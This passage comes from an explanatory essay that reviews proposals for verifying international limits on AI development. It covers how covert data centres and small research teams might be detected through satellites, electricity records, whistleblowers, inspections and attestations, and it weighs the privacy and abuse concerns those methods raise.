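| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | From satellites or aircraft | In electricity records |
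|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | A very large load, unless the site generates its own power |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building | A large, steady load, though factories and cryptocurrency mines have them too |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Hard to tell from a hospital, hotel or cold store |
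| 100 | About 100 kW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | Lost among millions of businesses |

The boundary at about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests mainly on one test of a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. The result also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the buildings. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment might reveal an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a whole country.

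Documents and informants can reveal sites that look ordinary from outside. They are less useful for finding smaller sites, because those employ fewer people and need fewer permits.

### Research that needs little hardware

Some governments might agree to limit chips and also ban research that makes AI more capable. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how they could check that others were obeying. He cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the technical innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s fit in a single server and use about as much electricity as a few kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

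Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, as Allison and Herzog note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), because bomb design is hard to detect. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but early research needs very few of them.

The later stages of AI research may need much more computing power. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large model, so researchers have to test them at a larger scale, where the tests are easier to detect. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code used for training on declared clusters for important methods that were not previously known. A secret team could still invent such a method, but its government would risk exposure by using it on those clusters. The review would not help if the government also had a large hidden cluster. It is also unclear how far a small team could get without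 a large cluster, because no one has publicly established how much a lack of computing power limits AI research.

Scher's catalogue contains 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding or discouraging covert projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves, and five are for checking what declared chips do. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. He ranks the mechanisms in each group by informally judging their costs and benefits.

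For finding covert projects, he ranks whistleblowing first, partly because it intrudes so little on everyone else. Intelligence work on known suspects comes second, and intelligence work to find unknown ones comes third. All three methods have been used for a long time and need no new technology. They can reveal a project that looks like an ordinary office, since an informant may know its purpose and an intelligence agency may notice its hiring, messages or payments for rented chips. But he expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it has so little physical equipment.

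A government could also allow interviews and searches under warrant. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results because the work is difficult, so a search may find notes even where there is no unusual equipment. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the warrants. The treaty banning chemical weapons already allows inspections of any site at short notice, with no right of refusal, but no country has ever used that power.

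Signed statements are the sixth of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. In Scher's version, an organisation would regularly submit attestations from at least five employees in different divisions, saying that no banned research was under way or planned. He thinks this would be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Such an adversary could choose people who knew nothing or were willing to lie. Only declared organisations would have to submit attestations, so the staff of a secret government laboratory would not be asked to sign. Attestations would be more useful inside an ordinary company, where an honest manager might investigate before signing.

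### Making it possible to report a secret project

A whistleblower needs a safe way to talk and a reason to take the risk. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests offering asylum to people who report on their own government, and to their families.

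Anonymous reporting websites may not be enough, because a government could watch its employees' screens or tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a nearby office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same time, so that its length would not reveal who had reported something. Visitors could read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work. An electrician who had never heard of a secret project might notice, for example, that a building had twice the wiring its declared computers needed.

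The list of visitors would not include the staff of an undeclared site, but it might include some of the people who supplied the site, because chip suppliers, power engineers and builders also work for declared companies. The verifier could check the list against publications and social media. Any impostor the government sent would be another person who could reveal the deception.

Large rewards may also attract false reports like Curveball's story about Iraqi weapons trucks. The paper proposes paying only for allegations that somebody else can confirm. That would discourage false reports, but an honest researcher who knew of a small project that left nothing to inspect might go unrewarded.

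Automation could weaken all these methods. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a government will need fewer people for a secret project, and eventually perhaps only computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation. People would also still have to build and guard any large data centre.

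### One search, two kinds of project

The formula for an empty search can show how much harder it is to rule out a small project than a large one. The starting figures are all assumptions. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a government has a secret data centre known to 300 people, and the same chance that it has a secret research team of ten. Ordinary staff each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, and carefully vetted staff 0.1 per cent. A physical search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the data centre and no chance of finding the team's one server.

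| | Data centre, ordinary staff | Data centre, vetted staff | Research team, ordinary staff | Research team, vetted staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody reports it | 95% | 26% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the physical search finds it | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Detection probability, d | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability that it exists, after finding nothing | 0.6% | 8% | 18% | 20% |

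With ordinary staff, an empty search almost rules out the data centre. With vetted staff, it is much weaker evidence, though it still lowers the probability by more than half. The search hardly changes the probability that the research team exists, so an honest government could open every building it had and still be unable to show that there was no such team.

The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which is too optimistic if they all fear the same police force. It also gives both projects the same prior probability, although a government may be more likely to try the cheaper one. If the prior probability of a research team were 40 per cent, finding nothing would lower it to about 38 per cent with ordinary staff.

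A ban could lower the prior probability that private researchers are running a secret project. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. But people working on their government's orders would have much less reason to fear its courts.

### Privacy, misuse and feasibility

Checking small projects would mean monitoring many people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring gaming computers could threaten privacy if groups of them became good enough to train advanced models. They respond that some methods are much less intrusive than others, since a camera in a data centre reveals less than repeating its owner's computations. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which excludes ordinary users and small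 laboratories. This limit protects privacy well, but it also removes most of the chance of finding a small secret team by monitoring chips.

Scher also lists monitoring software on researchers' work computers and secure workplaces that ban personal devices. To limit the intrusion, he suggests that an automated system scan the code and alert a person only when it finds a possible violation. Inspectors would still have to know that the system had scanned all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

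Governments could also abuse these powers. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. He says some mechanisms would need extremely careful safeguards, which he leaves to later work. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to agree before anyone could disable a country's chips. Scher's list includes research into better lie detectors, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because of how governments might use the detectors. Their caution seems right, because scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening, as Scher concedes, and a government could use an unreliable test to punish dissidents as easily as a reliable one.

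A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues answer that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. A country that expected an attack on its data centres might not find this precedent reassuring.

The proposals also might not work in practice. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Scher and Thiergart reply that physical access can often replace missing technology, which is true if governments will grant that access. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes out of their analysis and admit that these may stop an agreement before the technical limits do.

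Even a verification system that worked would weaken as researchers learned to build equally capable models with fewer chips. If a dangerous model that needed 100,000 chips came to need only 1,000, investigators would have to account for 99.995 per cent of today's chips to rule out a hidden cluster by counting, and satellites would probably not find the building that housed it. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before the capabilities spread. They do not expect it to hold such models back indefinitely.
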